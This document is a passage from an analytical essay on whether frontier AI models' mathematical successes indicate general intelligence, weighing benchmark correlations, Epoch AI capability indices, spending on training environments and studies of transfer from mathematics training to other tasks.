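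Ten results that OpenAI released in August are closer to what Hilton described. Each settled or substantially advanced a problem whose main result had not improved for at least a decade, and OpenAI put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem. Willison (2026) notes in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without success. That number matters because Hilton's definition requires a system that nearly always succeeds when a proof is within reach. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, which suggests that success was still inconsistent, though some of the other 66 might take human mathematicians much longer than ten years.

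It is too early to judge the other half, about white-collar work, because Hilton was describing a gap that would last several years, most of which are still to come. The café in Stockholm and the 15 loss-making businesses fit his expectations, but they would also fit with AI catching up in 2027. As his argument would predict, the white-collar job that AI has changed most is programming, which has many tasks that a program can check.

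### Algebraicness and new concepts

Even within mathematics, some achievements may be better evidence of general intelligence than others. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 debate, the AI safety researchers Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski discuss how soon AI will match human intelligence in general. Benson-Tilsen cares most about what he calls originary ideas, which a mind comes up with for itself rather than copying from a source such as a book. These ideas need not be new to the world, so a child who works out what a chair is before learning the word has had one.

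A reader raised AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, as a possible counterexample. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to computer programs, a verifier scores the results, and the next round starts from the best programs. By late May 2025, four mathematicians had tried it on 67 problems and it had slightly improved the best known solutions to 23, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

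Benson-Tilsen was not impressed, because he expected plenty of gains wherever there was "algebraicness to chew through", which roughly means structure that a system can exploit by repeatedly applying known operations. He thought that finding a way to open up a new area to this kind of work would be weak evidence of general intelligence, while originating mathematical concepts would be fairly strong evidence.

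*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2025) uses a classic puzzle as an example of a problem that calls for an invented concept. Two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, leaving 62 squares, and the puzzle is whether 31 dominoes can cover them if each domino covers two adjacent squares. A computer could eventually rule out every arrangement, but the answer also follows from colouring the squares black and white, as on a normal board. Each domino covers one square of each colour, while the missing corners are both the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, and the task is impossible. Colour is not part of the rules about dominoes, but once someone thinks of it the answer is obvious, and the same argument works for larger boards.

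The puzzle also shows a weakness in Benson-Tilsen's distinction, at least as an account of what training can produce. A proof checker doesn't assess concepts, but it does accept the proofs they make possible. If colouring the board helps a model find more proofs, training will reinforce looking for similar ideas. Verifiable rewards can therefore encourage new concepts indirectly, as long as those concepts lead to something the verifier can check. A new concept in ethics doesn't lead to a proof that can be checked in this way.

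AI had achieved far more by late 2026 than AlphaEvolve had in 2025, but it is hard to say how much of this involved new concepts. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that OpenAI's Noam Brown said in August 2026 that the company's Astra model was not building new branches of mathematics. The later Riemann proof might be different, but nobody has understood it yet. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The proof's 17 million lines could contain an idea that mathematicians will use for a century, or just a very large amount of algebra.

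Benson-Tilsen later conceded that new concepts might be a poor test. This seems right, because a short script could print thousands of definitions by combining standard properties of geometric spaces, and a few would probably be new and useful. An AI that came up with a concept as fruitful as curvature would be much more impressive.

### What would count against this view

If training only on verifiable tasks made models much better at open-ended work, that would be the clearest evidence against the view that mathematics is special because its answers can be checked. Small improvements would not be enough, since Hilton expects some transfer anyway. Better essays from a company's new model would not be enough either, because companies also train their models on human preferences. Settling the question requires an experiment that isolates the effect of the verifiable training.

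Poor results on checkable tasks that nobody had trained for would count against the simple view that models are good at whatever a program can check. In an example Karpathy mentions, leading models for some time miscounted the letters in the word "strawberry", although a single line of code can check the answer. Developers have since fixed the problem. A defender could reply that a verifier makes good training possible, and that nobody had bothered to do that training for counting letters. The reply is reasonable, but it means that to predict how well a model will do at a task, we need to know what its developers chose to train it on as well as whether a program can check the answer.

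## The case that each ability has to be trained for separately

A model may be good at mathematics mainly because its developers paid for a great deal of mathematical training. A cheap way to check answers would lower the cost of that training, but the model would still gain little besides mathematical ability. To predict how well it drafts contracts or runs a café, we would need to know how much its developers had spent on training it for those tasks.

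### The deep world and the contingent world

When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table in which the model had the best score on nineteen benchmarks. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, finds such tables odd because models tend to improve at once on many benchmarks that supposedly measure different things. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, he describes two possible worlds that would produce this pattern.

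In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that seem unrelated. A developer can only improve the model by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models can have many separate abilities, and a developer has to do unrelated work to improve each one. Scores on different tasks would still rise together there, because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on all of them.

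Benchmark tables look much the same in both worlds, and a small change to the formula for human test scores shows why. In the contingent world there is no general factor g, but there is a developer's total effort, which depends on its money, its computing power and the techniques known at the time. We can write

score = b + f,

where b is the contribution of total effort and f is how much the developer favors this ability over others. Assume that f is unrelated to b and to the developer's preferences about other abilities. If b has a standard deviation of 2 across models and f has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between any two abilities is 2²/(2² + 1²) = 0.8. A statistician would find a strong general factor in these scores, although it would measure budgets and dates.

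Comparing only models from about the same date helps, because b then varies less. If the standard deviation of b falls to 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.2. The correlation could even become negative if developers had equal budgets, since money spent on one ability would not be available for another. But some companies are much richer than others even at a single date, so a moderate correlation would still be hard to interpret.

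Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent world, partly because of a minor pattern in the scores nicknamed "Claudiness", though he calls this weak evidence.

### Chess and Go programs

Board games provide the clearest examples of separate abilities. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. Neither program could do anything except play its own game. AlphaGo took a Go position as input and produced a move, so it couldn't accept a question about a contract.

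Deep Blue and AlphaGo count against the argument that nobody could prove the Riemann hypothesis without being at least somewhat good at thinking in general. Before Deep Blue, one could have made the same argument about chess, because grandmasters plan ahead, abandon bad ideas early and judge positions that are too complicated to calculate. Deep Blue made up for lacking much of this skill by examining about 200 million positions a second. AlphaGo is stronger evidence because it relied much less on brute-force search. Its neural networks had learned to judge which moves were promising and who was winning, which is close to what people mean by intuition, but they could do this only for Go.

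AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one algorithm, but DeepMind had to train a separate network for each game. A general method therefore produced abilities specific to each game. The general-purpose methods that OpenAI's researchers credit for their success in mathematics could likewise produce abilities specific to the domains they are used to train.

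But unlike AlphaGo, a frontier model learns from text about nearly everything before it learns to prove theorems, and it can at least attempt any task that people can put into words. OpenAI's model used tools from a distant branch of mathematics to refute Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, whereas a Go program has no other fields to draw on. So the game programs prove that superhuman skill at a hard intellectual task can be narrow, but they don't show how narrow a language model's skill is.

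Breadth also makes a model harder to test. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that a system with one purpose needs testing on only a very narrow range of tasks, while a general-purpose system's tasks vary in so many ways that nobody can try every combination. In the deep world this would matter little, because a modest sample of tasks would reveal the level of the underlying ability. In the contingent world, any untested task might be one that no developer had trained for.

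### What developers pay for

Burnham thinks developers' heavy investment in specialised data is stronger evidence for the contingent world than anything in the scores. Much of this money goes on reinforcement learning environments, where a model can practise a kind of work. Writing for Epoch AI in early 2026, Barber and Denain described the market based on answers from 18 people at AI companies and at startups that build environments.

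One training environment imitates a Bloomberg terminal, which traders use to look up financial data. A task might ask the model for the five-year growth rates of several companies, and a grader then checks the figures. Mathematics needs almost no simulated software, since a problem with a known answer is enough. Mathematics and programming were the first two fields in which developers trained models on graded tasks. By early 2026, demand was growing fastest for environments covering office work, such as filing expense reports, making slides from a brief and updating customer records.

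A copy of a website cost around $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product such as the messaging service Slack could cost around $300,000. Individual tasks usually cost between $200 and $2,000. The Information, a technology news site, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic was discussing spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At those prices, $1 billion spent on tasks alone would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them.

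The most reliable figure for 2026 covers training data more broadly. Mercor, a company that hires experts to write tasks and grade models' answers, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, of which about 91%, or roughly $560 million, came from developers of general-purpose models. These figures come from a financial document seen by The Information and reported in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). Estimates for the whole industry are rougher. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (许) reports that analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the leading labs' data budgets to exceed $10 billion in 2026.

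Nobody outside the companies seems to know how much of this money goes to RL environments. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investor Wing VC, estimated that Anthropic spends only tens of millions of dollars a year on them, and that this will likely grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even then, it would probably be far below $1 billion.

Developers have not relied on mathematics to teach their models everything else. Companies were still paying for training in how to file expenses when AI could already win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. In October 2026, recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Developers would have little reason to pay for this if training on proofs also produced good legal judgement.

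### Why heavy spending is compatible with transfer

Burnham acknowledges, though, that developers might be buying specialised data even if reinforcement learning transfers very well between tasks. Varied practice could be the best way to raise a general ability. One researcher told Barber and Denain that training tasks should resemble one another and draw on common skills, which would be odd advice if training on one task didn't help with others.

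Some of what developers buy is also closer to knowledge than to ability. Even brilliant new employees have to learn how the company's accounting software works, which they do in their first few weeks. A model that keeps no memory between sessions would have to relearn it each time, so it makes sense to teach it the software in training.

The amount of practice each new skill takes would be more informative than total spending. Suppose a model needed 1,000 tasks to become reliable with spreadsheets. If it then needed another 1,000 to become reliable with customer databases, the two abilities would look separate. If it needed only 100, most of the skill must have carried over. Total spending will rise in both cases if developers add new skills quickly enough, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

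The same ambiguity affects the claim in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. Demand could grow even in the deep world. A more capable model should need less teaching for each job, but it would also be worth using for more jobs, so companies might buy more teaching in total. As chief executive of Mercor, which sells this teaching, Foody also has an obvious interest in the claim.

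The price of training data understates what a specialised ability costs, because developers also need computing power to train on the tasks they buy. Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the startup Mechanize of about $2,400 in computing per task, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. Developers spend much more on computing than on data. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Because some computing goes towards training on specialised tasks, data's small share of the budget doesn't show that most of the money goes towards a general ability.

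The founder of an environment startup also told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but don't transfer to other abilities as well as some alternatives. The founder sells environments and may not be impartial. Still, the remark points to a plausible position between Burnham's two extremes, in which some kinds of training improve many abilities but mathematics is not one of the best.

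### Early language models

Language models provide the main historical evidence for the deep world. Researchers used to build separate systems to translate text, summarise it or answer questions about it. Then models that had only learned to predict the next token on loosely selected web text began to outperform the specialised systems on one task after another, though no one had trained them for each task. This should not have happened if every ability needed its own deliberate work.

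A defender of the contingent view can reply that the web contains many exercises that nobody planned. A page that gives a French sentence followed by its English version is a translation exercise, and an article that ends with a summary is an exercise in summarising. A model that learns to predict such pages practises thousands of tasks, so the early models might have acquired many separate abilities at once. They showed that developers didn't have to teach each ability deliberately, but not that a model could do well at tasks unlike anything in its training text.

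Burnham ends with a question from the writer Steve Newman about how far developers can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution". A task is in distribution if it resembles what the model practised in training. Burnham doubts that there is any limit in principle. But if each ability has to be trained for separately, developers would have to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark, and AI would keep improving across the board only as long as they could keep paying. Open-ended work would be among the most expensive to train for, because people would have to grade so much of it, and success in mathematics would not make that training cheaper.

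He proposes testing models on an unusual task they could not have seen in training, and checking whether their scores rise with their general capability. This is hard for outsiders, who don't know what the training data contained and so can't be sure what counts as unusual. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which could make abilities look more separate than they are.

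Epoch AI now publishes something close to this test. It has models play Earthborne Rangers, a cooperative card game, and compares how many of 21 objectives they achieve with what their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) would predict. If all the models fell near the predicted line, that would be evidence for a shared general ability, and a wide scatter would favor the view that each ability has to be trained for separately. Even a close fit wouldn't settle whether the scores predict open-ended work, because the game's objectives are fixed.

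### Where the three views disagree

A gap between AI systems' performance in mathematics and in business in 2026 is compatible with all three views. If mathematics measures a general ability, the gap should narrow. If the main obstacle is the difficulty of checking answers, the gap should widen until someone finds a cheap and reliable way to grade open-ended work. If abilities are separate, the gap could narrow or widen, depending on which ones developers pay to train.

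Developers have neglected some tasks that a program can check, as they once neglected letter-counting. Such tasks help to separate the last two explanations. Anyone who expects models to do badly at them until developers train for them already accepts part of the contingent view.

Choosing which mathematical problems are worth solving is a useful test because it requires much of the same knowledge as proving theorems, but no program can check the choice. If models became much better at proofs without becoming better at choosing problems, a lack of mathematical knowledge would probably not explain the difference.

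| | Mathematics measures a general ability | Mathematics is special because answers can be checked | Each ability needs its own training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do scores still correlate among models of the same date? | Yes, including scores on open-ended work | Yes among verifiable tasks, but more weakly between those and open-ended work | Weakly, except where richer developers spend more on everything |
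| Does training only on mathematics help with open-ended work? | Yes, substantially | Somewhat, but less as the mathematics becomes more advanced | Hardly at all |
| Does the gap narrow or widen as mathematics improves? | Narrows | Widens, until someone can grade open-ended work cheaply and reliably | Either, depending on what developers spend on open-ended work |
| Do neglected but verifiable tasks lag too? | Not by much | No, if checkability alone matters | Yes, until a developer pays for the training |
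| Does judgement within mathematics keep pace with proof? | Yes | No | Only if developers train models for it directly |

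## Whether models that are better at mathematics are better at other tasks

Models that score well in mathematics usually also score well in coding, science and general reasoning. This may partly reflect general progress, since newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. Among models released around the same time, the correlation is probably weaker, and the best model in mathematics is not always the best at other tasks.

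### How similar the rankings are

A rank correlation measures whether two tests put models in the same order. It ignores the scores and uses only the positions. If n models take both tests, there are no ties, and d is the difference between a model's two positions, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Suppose the five models that come first to fifth in mathematics come second, third, first, fourth and fifth in coding. The differences in rank are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0, so their squares add up to 6, and the rank correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

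Epoch AI calculated this for every pair among 17 benchmarks (elsewhere it says 15) and found a median of 0.73, close to the example. It also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The 0.68 includes pairs without a mathematics benchmark, such as coding and reasoning. If mathematics is typical, a coding test predicts how models rank in mathematics almost as well as a second mathematics test would.

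Epoch AI used ranks because equal gains in benchmark scores don't always reflect equal improvements. A model that goes from 95% to 98% may have improved as much as one that goes from 50% to 65%. Ranks avoid this problem because they depend only on the order of the scores.

Some of the correlations are based on very few models, because Epoch AI required each pair of tests to have only five models in common. If the order of five models on the second test were random, the rank correlation would still be 0.7 or more about 12% of the time. The median across more than 100 pairs is less affected by chance than any single correlation, though many of the pairs share the same models.

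### How release dates inflate the correlation

Suppose 12 models, four from each of three generations, take a test in mathematics and a test in business. The generations average 20, 40 and 60 on both tests. In each generation, one model scores five points above the generation's average on both tests, and another scores five points below on both. A third scores five points above in mathematics and five below in business, and the fourth does the reverse. Within a generation, the correlation between the two scores is exactly 0, so a model's mathematics score does not help predict its business score.

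Now put all 12 models together. The generation averages differ from the overall average by −20, 0 and 20, so they contribute (20² + 0² + 20²)/3 ≈ 267 to the variance of each test. They also contribute 267 to the covariance, because they are the same on both tests. The five-point deviations add 5² = 25 to each variance and nothing to the covariance. The correlation is therefore

267 / (267 + 25) ≈ 0.91.

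Using ranks instead of scores doesn't solve the problem, since the rank correlation is also 0.91. If every model above its generation's average in mathematics were below that generation's average in business, the correlation within each generation would be −1, but the overall correlation would still be (267 − 25)/(267 + 25) ≈ 0.83. Anyone who used the overall correlation to choose between two models of the latest generation would then pick the worse one for business whenever their mathematics scores differed.

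Real models released at different times also differ much more than models available at the same time. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 when it came out in September 2026, compared with 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap between first and third was equal to less than four months of progress at that rate.

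Epoch AI points out this problem itself. One of its benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. Its results run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, which tests whether models can follow long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking has more room to differ from others. In a shorter summary, Epoch AI adds that time helps explain some high correlations on benchmarks where current models differ, such as METR Time Horizons and FrontierMath.

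### A general component and a Claude component

Principal component analysis replaces many test scores with a few weighted sums, called components, that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. In the simplest case, there are two tests, with scores measured in standard deviations from the average. If the scores have a positive correlation r, the main component is their sum, which accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the total variance. That is 90% when r is 0.8, so a single number describes each model almost as well as two, but it falls to 50% when r is 0, which is no more than either test accounts for alone.

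Burnham applied this method to the benchmark scores behind the ECI. Epoch AI reports that one component accounted for about half the variance and that its weights were all positive, so a model that improved on any of these benchmarks would get a higher total. The weights were 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, 0.28 for a mock version of an American mathematics competition, and 0.25 for the easier tiers of FrontierMath. Competition mathematics therefore looks much like the other tests in these data. FrontierMath's Tier 4 had a weight of 0.19, the lowest of the 12 that Burnham lists, perhaps because most models then scored close to zero on it, so it could hardly separate them.

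Burnham compared each component with the components of random data of the same shape. Only one other component was larger than chance would produce, and only by a borderline amount. Its largest weights were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer's desktop | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer's desktop | +0.35 |
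| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting physical motion from pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Answering questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model scores highly on this component if it is good at working as an agent but relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. In Burnham's table, the five models with the highest scores were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

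Burnham's explanation is that Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and that this had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If so, this suggests that models of high general ability can be strong at agent work without being equally strong at mathematics. It does not show the reverse, whether mathematical skill brings skill at other work.

The data have two weaknesses. The models were released over several years, so the general component includes the effect of release dates. Many scores were also missing, because few models have been tested on every benchmark. Burnham filled each gap with an average from the five most similar models, which tends to make models look more regular than they are and could hide specialities.

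### Comparing models of the same date

The mathematics and software versions of the ECI allow a comparison in which time plays almost no part. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula behind them:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α determines how steeply scores rise with capability. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and an α of 0.1, the formula predicts 73% for a model with a capability of 170 and 60% for one with a capability of 164. Epoch AI first estimates all three quantities from all the benchmarks. To obtain a model's Math-ECI, it keeps D and α fixed and estimates C again from the mathematics benchmarks alone.

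GPT-6 Astra's record Math-ECI of 170 means that it does as well in mathematics as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170, although its own general ECI is 166. The frontier advances by 14 points a year, so the six-point gap between Astra's scores for mathematics and software engineering equals about five months of progress. A gap of that size can reverse the order of two leading models, as it did when Barry and Lee compared Astra with Fable 5.1. But it is small compared with the progress of the past few years. OpenAI's o1-mini had an ECI of about 137 in September 2024, so Astra would beat it in both fields.

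Anthropic's models have long been better at software engineering than at mathematics, relative to their general ability. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares their scores in the two fields with their general scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They did better than expected at software engineering in most generations, including recent ones. Their weakness in mathematics may be disappearing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general scores. Because the pattern lasted for several generations, it probably reflects what the company chose to work on rather than chance.

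This pattern is hard to explain if mathematics is special only because its answers can be checked. Software engineering is fairly verifiable too, so checkability alone gives no reason for the leader in one field to trail in the other. The difference is easy to explain if each ability needs its own training. It is also consistent with a general ability plus modest specialities, because six points is a small part of the scale.

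Epoch AI will calculate a domain score from as few as two benchmarks. Even on the general ECI, the 90% interval for o1-mini ran from 133 to 138, and if the intervals for today's models are similar, a lead of two or three points is not conclusive. The domain scores also can't show whether AI has improved faster in mathematics than in software engineering, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same pace as the general index. They can only show a sudden jump in one field or a change in how one company's models compare with the rest.

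In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 professional tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model with the record Math-ECI, came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Its overall lead is evidence for a general ability, since law is very different from mathematics. However, OpenAI may also have trained the model directly for law and finance, which would explain the ranking too.

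GPT-6 Astra leads in mathematics but had no clear advantage over Fable 5.1 in a test of Epoch AI's own work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two models shared the lead, with an average of 65% on the rubric, the written list of criteria for a good result. Two models are far too few for a correlation, but the comparison can help someone choosing a model.

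A high correlation would also not show how good the models are. If ten models ranked in the same order in mathematics and in research planning, the rank correlation would be 1 even if all ten planned research badly. Hong (2026) repeated the test with six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

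### Whether the general factor is weakening

We can remove most of the effect of time without dropping older models from the data. For each benchmark, we can fit a line that predicts a model's score from its release date, then subtract the predicted score from the actual one. A positive correlation between these differences on two benchmarks means that models that score higher than predicted on one tend to do so on the other.

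In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but 58% of the possible scores were missing. The main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks: school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH), short programming tasks (HumanEval), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and general knowledge (MMLU).

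The largest component accounted for 90% of the variance in the raw scores and 77% after Krakauer removed the trend over time. All ten correlations between the detrended scores were positive, with an average of 0.71. The correlation between competition mathematics and graduate-level science was among the highest, at 0.86. Improvement over time therefore explains some of the general factor, but not all of it. A model that is better at hard mathematics than expected for its release date is usually also better than expected at hard science.

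That still doesn't tell us why, because removing the effect of dates does not remove the effect of budgets.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor peaked and then declined. The main component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 77% among seven from April to September 2024. It accounted for 64% among four later models on a smaller set of four tests. Krakauer thinks that companies all took the same approach in the earlier period, using larger models and more data, and then began to specialise.

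This may be true, but the evidence is weak. A correlation of 0.71 between two tests, measured on seven models, has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.95, which is consistent with no change. Krakauer argues that time can't explain the decline, because models within a period are only months apart. But the earlier period lasted 13 months and the later one six, and scores on competition mathematics were rising by 34 points a year, so differences in date could have inflated the correlations more in the earlier period.

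Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the maximum score on a test, the differences between their scores depend more on luck and faulty questions, which lowers the correlation with other tests even if no one is specialising.

Krakauer also subtracted the general component from the scores and correlated what remained. Competition mathematics then correlated positively with science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), while most other correlations were negative. Krakauer takes the negative correlations as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another, but the method makes most of them inevitable. Subtracting the general component is almost the same as subtracting each model's average, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on another. With five tests of equal weight and equal remaining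 variance, the average correlation must be exactly −1/4, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

The grouping still suggests that hard mathematics may have more in common with hard science than with easy mathematics, because it puts the two mathematics tests in different groups. But Krakauer found no further component larger than chance would produce in any analysis with enough models to test for one.

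### Measurement error

Errors in the scores can make correlations look weaker than they are. A test has a reliability below 1 if another set of questions would give somewhat different results. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities. If the true correlation were 0.9 and both tests had a reliability of 0.8, we would observe 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Epoch AI's median of 0.73 could therefore be too low because of these errors, although release dates could also make it too high.

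Like Tier 4, the three easier tiers of FrontierMath needed correcting. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* reports errors in 43% of their original problems. Epoch AI adjusts the old scores so that a perfect model would get 100%, but this can't undo any effect of the faulty problems on how the models rank.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied such problems on a much larger scale, with more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. The leaderboard used six benchmarks, including competition mathematics, graduate-level science and following instructions. Because the researchers had the models' answers to individual questions, they could fit a statistical model in which the chance of a right answer depends on a general factor and a factor specific to the benchmark. This is close to the formula used for human test scores.

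They found a strong general factor that depended heavily on size, with larger models scoring higher on it. This relationship was very stable (reliability 0.97). The specific factor for mathematics had a weak and unstable relationship with size (reliability 0.18), but its relationships with most of the training methods had reliabilities of about 0.8 or more. A developer who makes a model larger can apparently expect improvement on all six tests, while particular kinds of training raise or lower its mathematics score separately.

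This helps explain how test scores can correlate strongly even though Claude and GPT have separate profiles. The general factor can account for most of the agreement between tests, while specific training determines which of two equally large models is better at mathematics. But larger models usually also get more data and computing power, so a general factor that rises with size could still be a measure of resources.

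The researchers also estimated where differences in leaderboard scores come from. The choice of benchmark accounted for 43% of the variance, because some tests are harder than others. The model's contributor accounted for about 9%, its architecture for 4%, and 2% came from how its developers had adapted it for use. The contributor's share reflects real differences in data and training methods as well as any training for the tests, and the leaderboard's records can't separate these.

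When the researchers reranked the models by the general factor, after adjusting for contributors and training methods, the order changed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.86. But only one of the roughly 40 models in the original top 1% stayed there. Some of the models with the highest scores on any test were lucky or had training especially suited to it, and these advantages don't carry over to the next test. A leaderboard can therefore help identify strong models without reliably showing which is strongest.

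These numbers may not apply to frontier models, because many entries on the leaderboard are slightly altered copies of a few original models, and most come from people with far fewer resources than OpenAI or Anthropic. The general lesson probably still applies, because choosing the top scorer from a large group always selects partly for luck.

### Almost all of these tests have automatic scoring

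Krakauer's core set and the leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues studied consist of tests that a program can mark. The ECI is broader, with 59 benchmarks and 264 models, but only a few of its benchmarks depend on judging quality. They include GDPval (professional work), the Remote Labor Index (freelance projects), a creative writing test, and LMCA, which compares a model's ratings of arguments with experts' ratings.

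A general factor based on such tests could therefore be narrower than it looks. If a company is good at reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or spends more on it, its models will score higher on tests of mathematics, coding and science together. The resulting factor might contribute little to an essay on free will. The median correlation of 0.68 between categories doesn't show whether models differ in general ability or only in their ability on verifiable tasks, because either would produce a high correlation on these tests. The two explanations lead to different predictions only for open-ended work, which these studies hardly cover.

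The most useful missing number is the correlation, among models released at the same time, between mathematics scores and scores that depend on human judgement. Epoch AI publishes LMCA scores, which are based on 2,140 expert ratings, but its description of the benchmark does not include their correlation with mathematics scores. Neither Krakauer nor Hardy and colleagues included a test of this kind.

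The correlation would be easy to calculate but hard to estimate precisely. With 16 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 0.9. That interval excludes zero, but it is too wide to show whether performance in mathematics predicts performance on other tasks well or poorly. A real sample of 16 frontier models would provide even less information, because only a handful of companies build them and models from the same company share data and training methods. Adding models from earlier years would enlarge the sample, but differences in release date would again inflate the correlation.

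## Whether training on mathematics improves open-ended work

Since mid-2025, several groups have trained small models on mathematics alone to test directly whether this improves their other skills. The training usually helped with programming, and in one study it also helped with conversation. But much of the improvement in conversation may come from teaching a model previously trained only to predict text to answer questions, and training on chat does that better.

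### A model trained only on mathematics

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba. A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training in how to answer people. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same 47,000 mathematics problems.

The researchers trained one copy with RLVR, which had it make 16 attempts at a time on each problem and about 1.1 million attempts over the whole run. They trained the other copy with SFT to imitate a larger model's solutions, after discarding those with wrong answers.

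Both copies became much better at mathematics. On the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, the base model solved 13% of the problems, the RLVR copy 56% and the SFT copy 52%.

To measure how much of the improvement carried over to other tasks, Huan and colleagues defined a Transferability Index. It starts from the relative gain on each test,

gain = (new score − old score) / old score.

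The index for a group of tests is then

index = 100% × (average gain on those tests) / (average gain on the mathematics tests).

An index of 100% means the other tests improved as much as mathematics did in relative terms. Zero means they didn't improve on average, and a negative index means they got worse.

One group consists of four tests that, according to the researchers, don't require reasoning:

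| Test | What it measures | Base model | After SFT | After RLVR | Relative gain from RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Answering questions about a passage in a dialogue | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 1.82 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense about time | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 | 0.09 |
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 | 0.01 |
| HaluEval | Telling facts from made-up content | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 | 0.14 |

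The four gains from RLVR average 0.516. The average gain on the four mathematics tests was 1.759, so the index is 0.516/1.759 = 29.3%.

Almost 90% of this apparently moderate transfer comes from CoQA, and without it the index would be about 5%. CoQA's rise from 10.0 to 28.2 is a large relative gain because the starting score was so low. An 18-point rise from 60 to 78 would have been a gain of only 0.3. The other three tests rose by an average of 4 percentage points, compared with 26 for mathematics.

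The 18-point rise on CoQA is also hard to interpret, because some of it may reflect more concise answers rather than better understanding. The test expects a short answer, and a base model that understands the passage can still get no credit if it keeps writing after it has answered.

Huan and colleagues also used four tests of reasoning outside mathematics: programming, graduate-level science, exams for healthcare specialists, and planning. The paper's table wrongly lists the RLVR copy's average on these tests as 60.0. The four scores average 51.0, which is still well above the base model's 30.2.

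Again, the index depends mostly on one test. On ACPBench, the planning test, the base model scored 10.7% and the RLVR copy 65.4%. The questions are multiple-choice, and random guessing would usually score above 10.7%, so the base model must often have failed to give a usable answer. The index is about 84% when calculated from all four scores (the paper reports 79.6%), but 15% without ACPBench.

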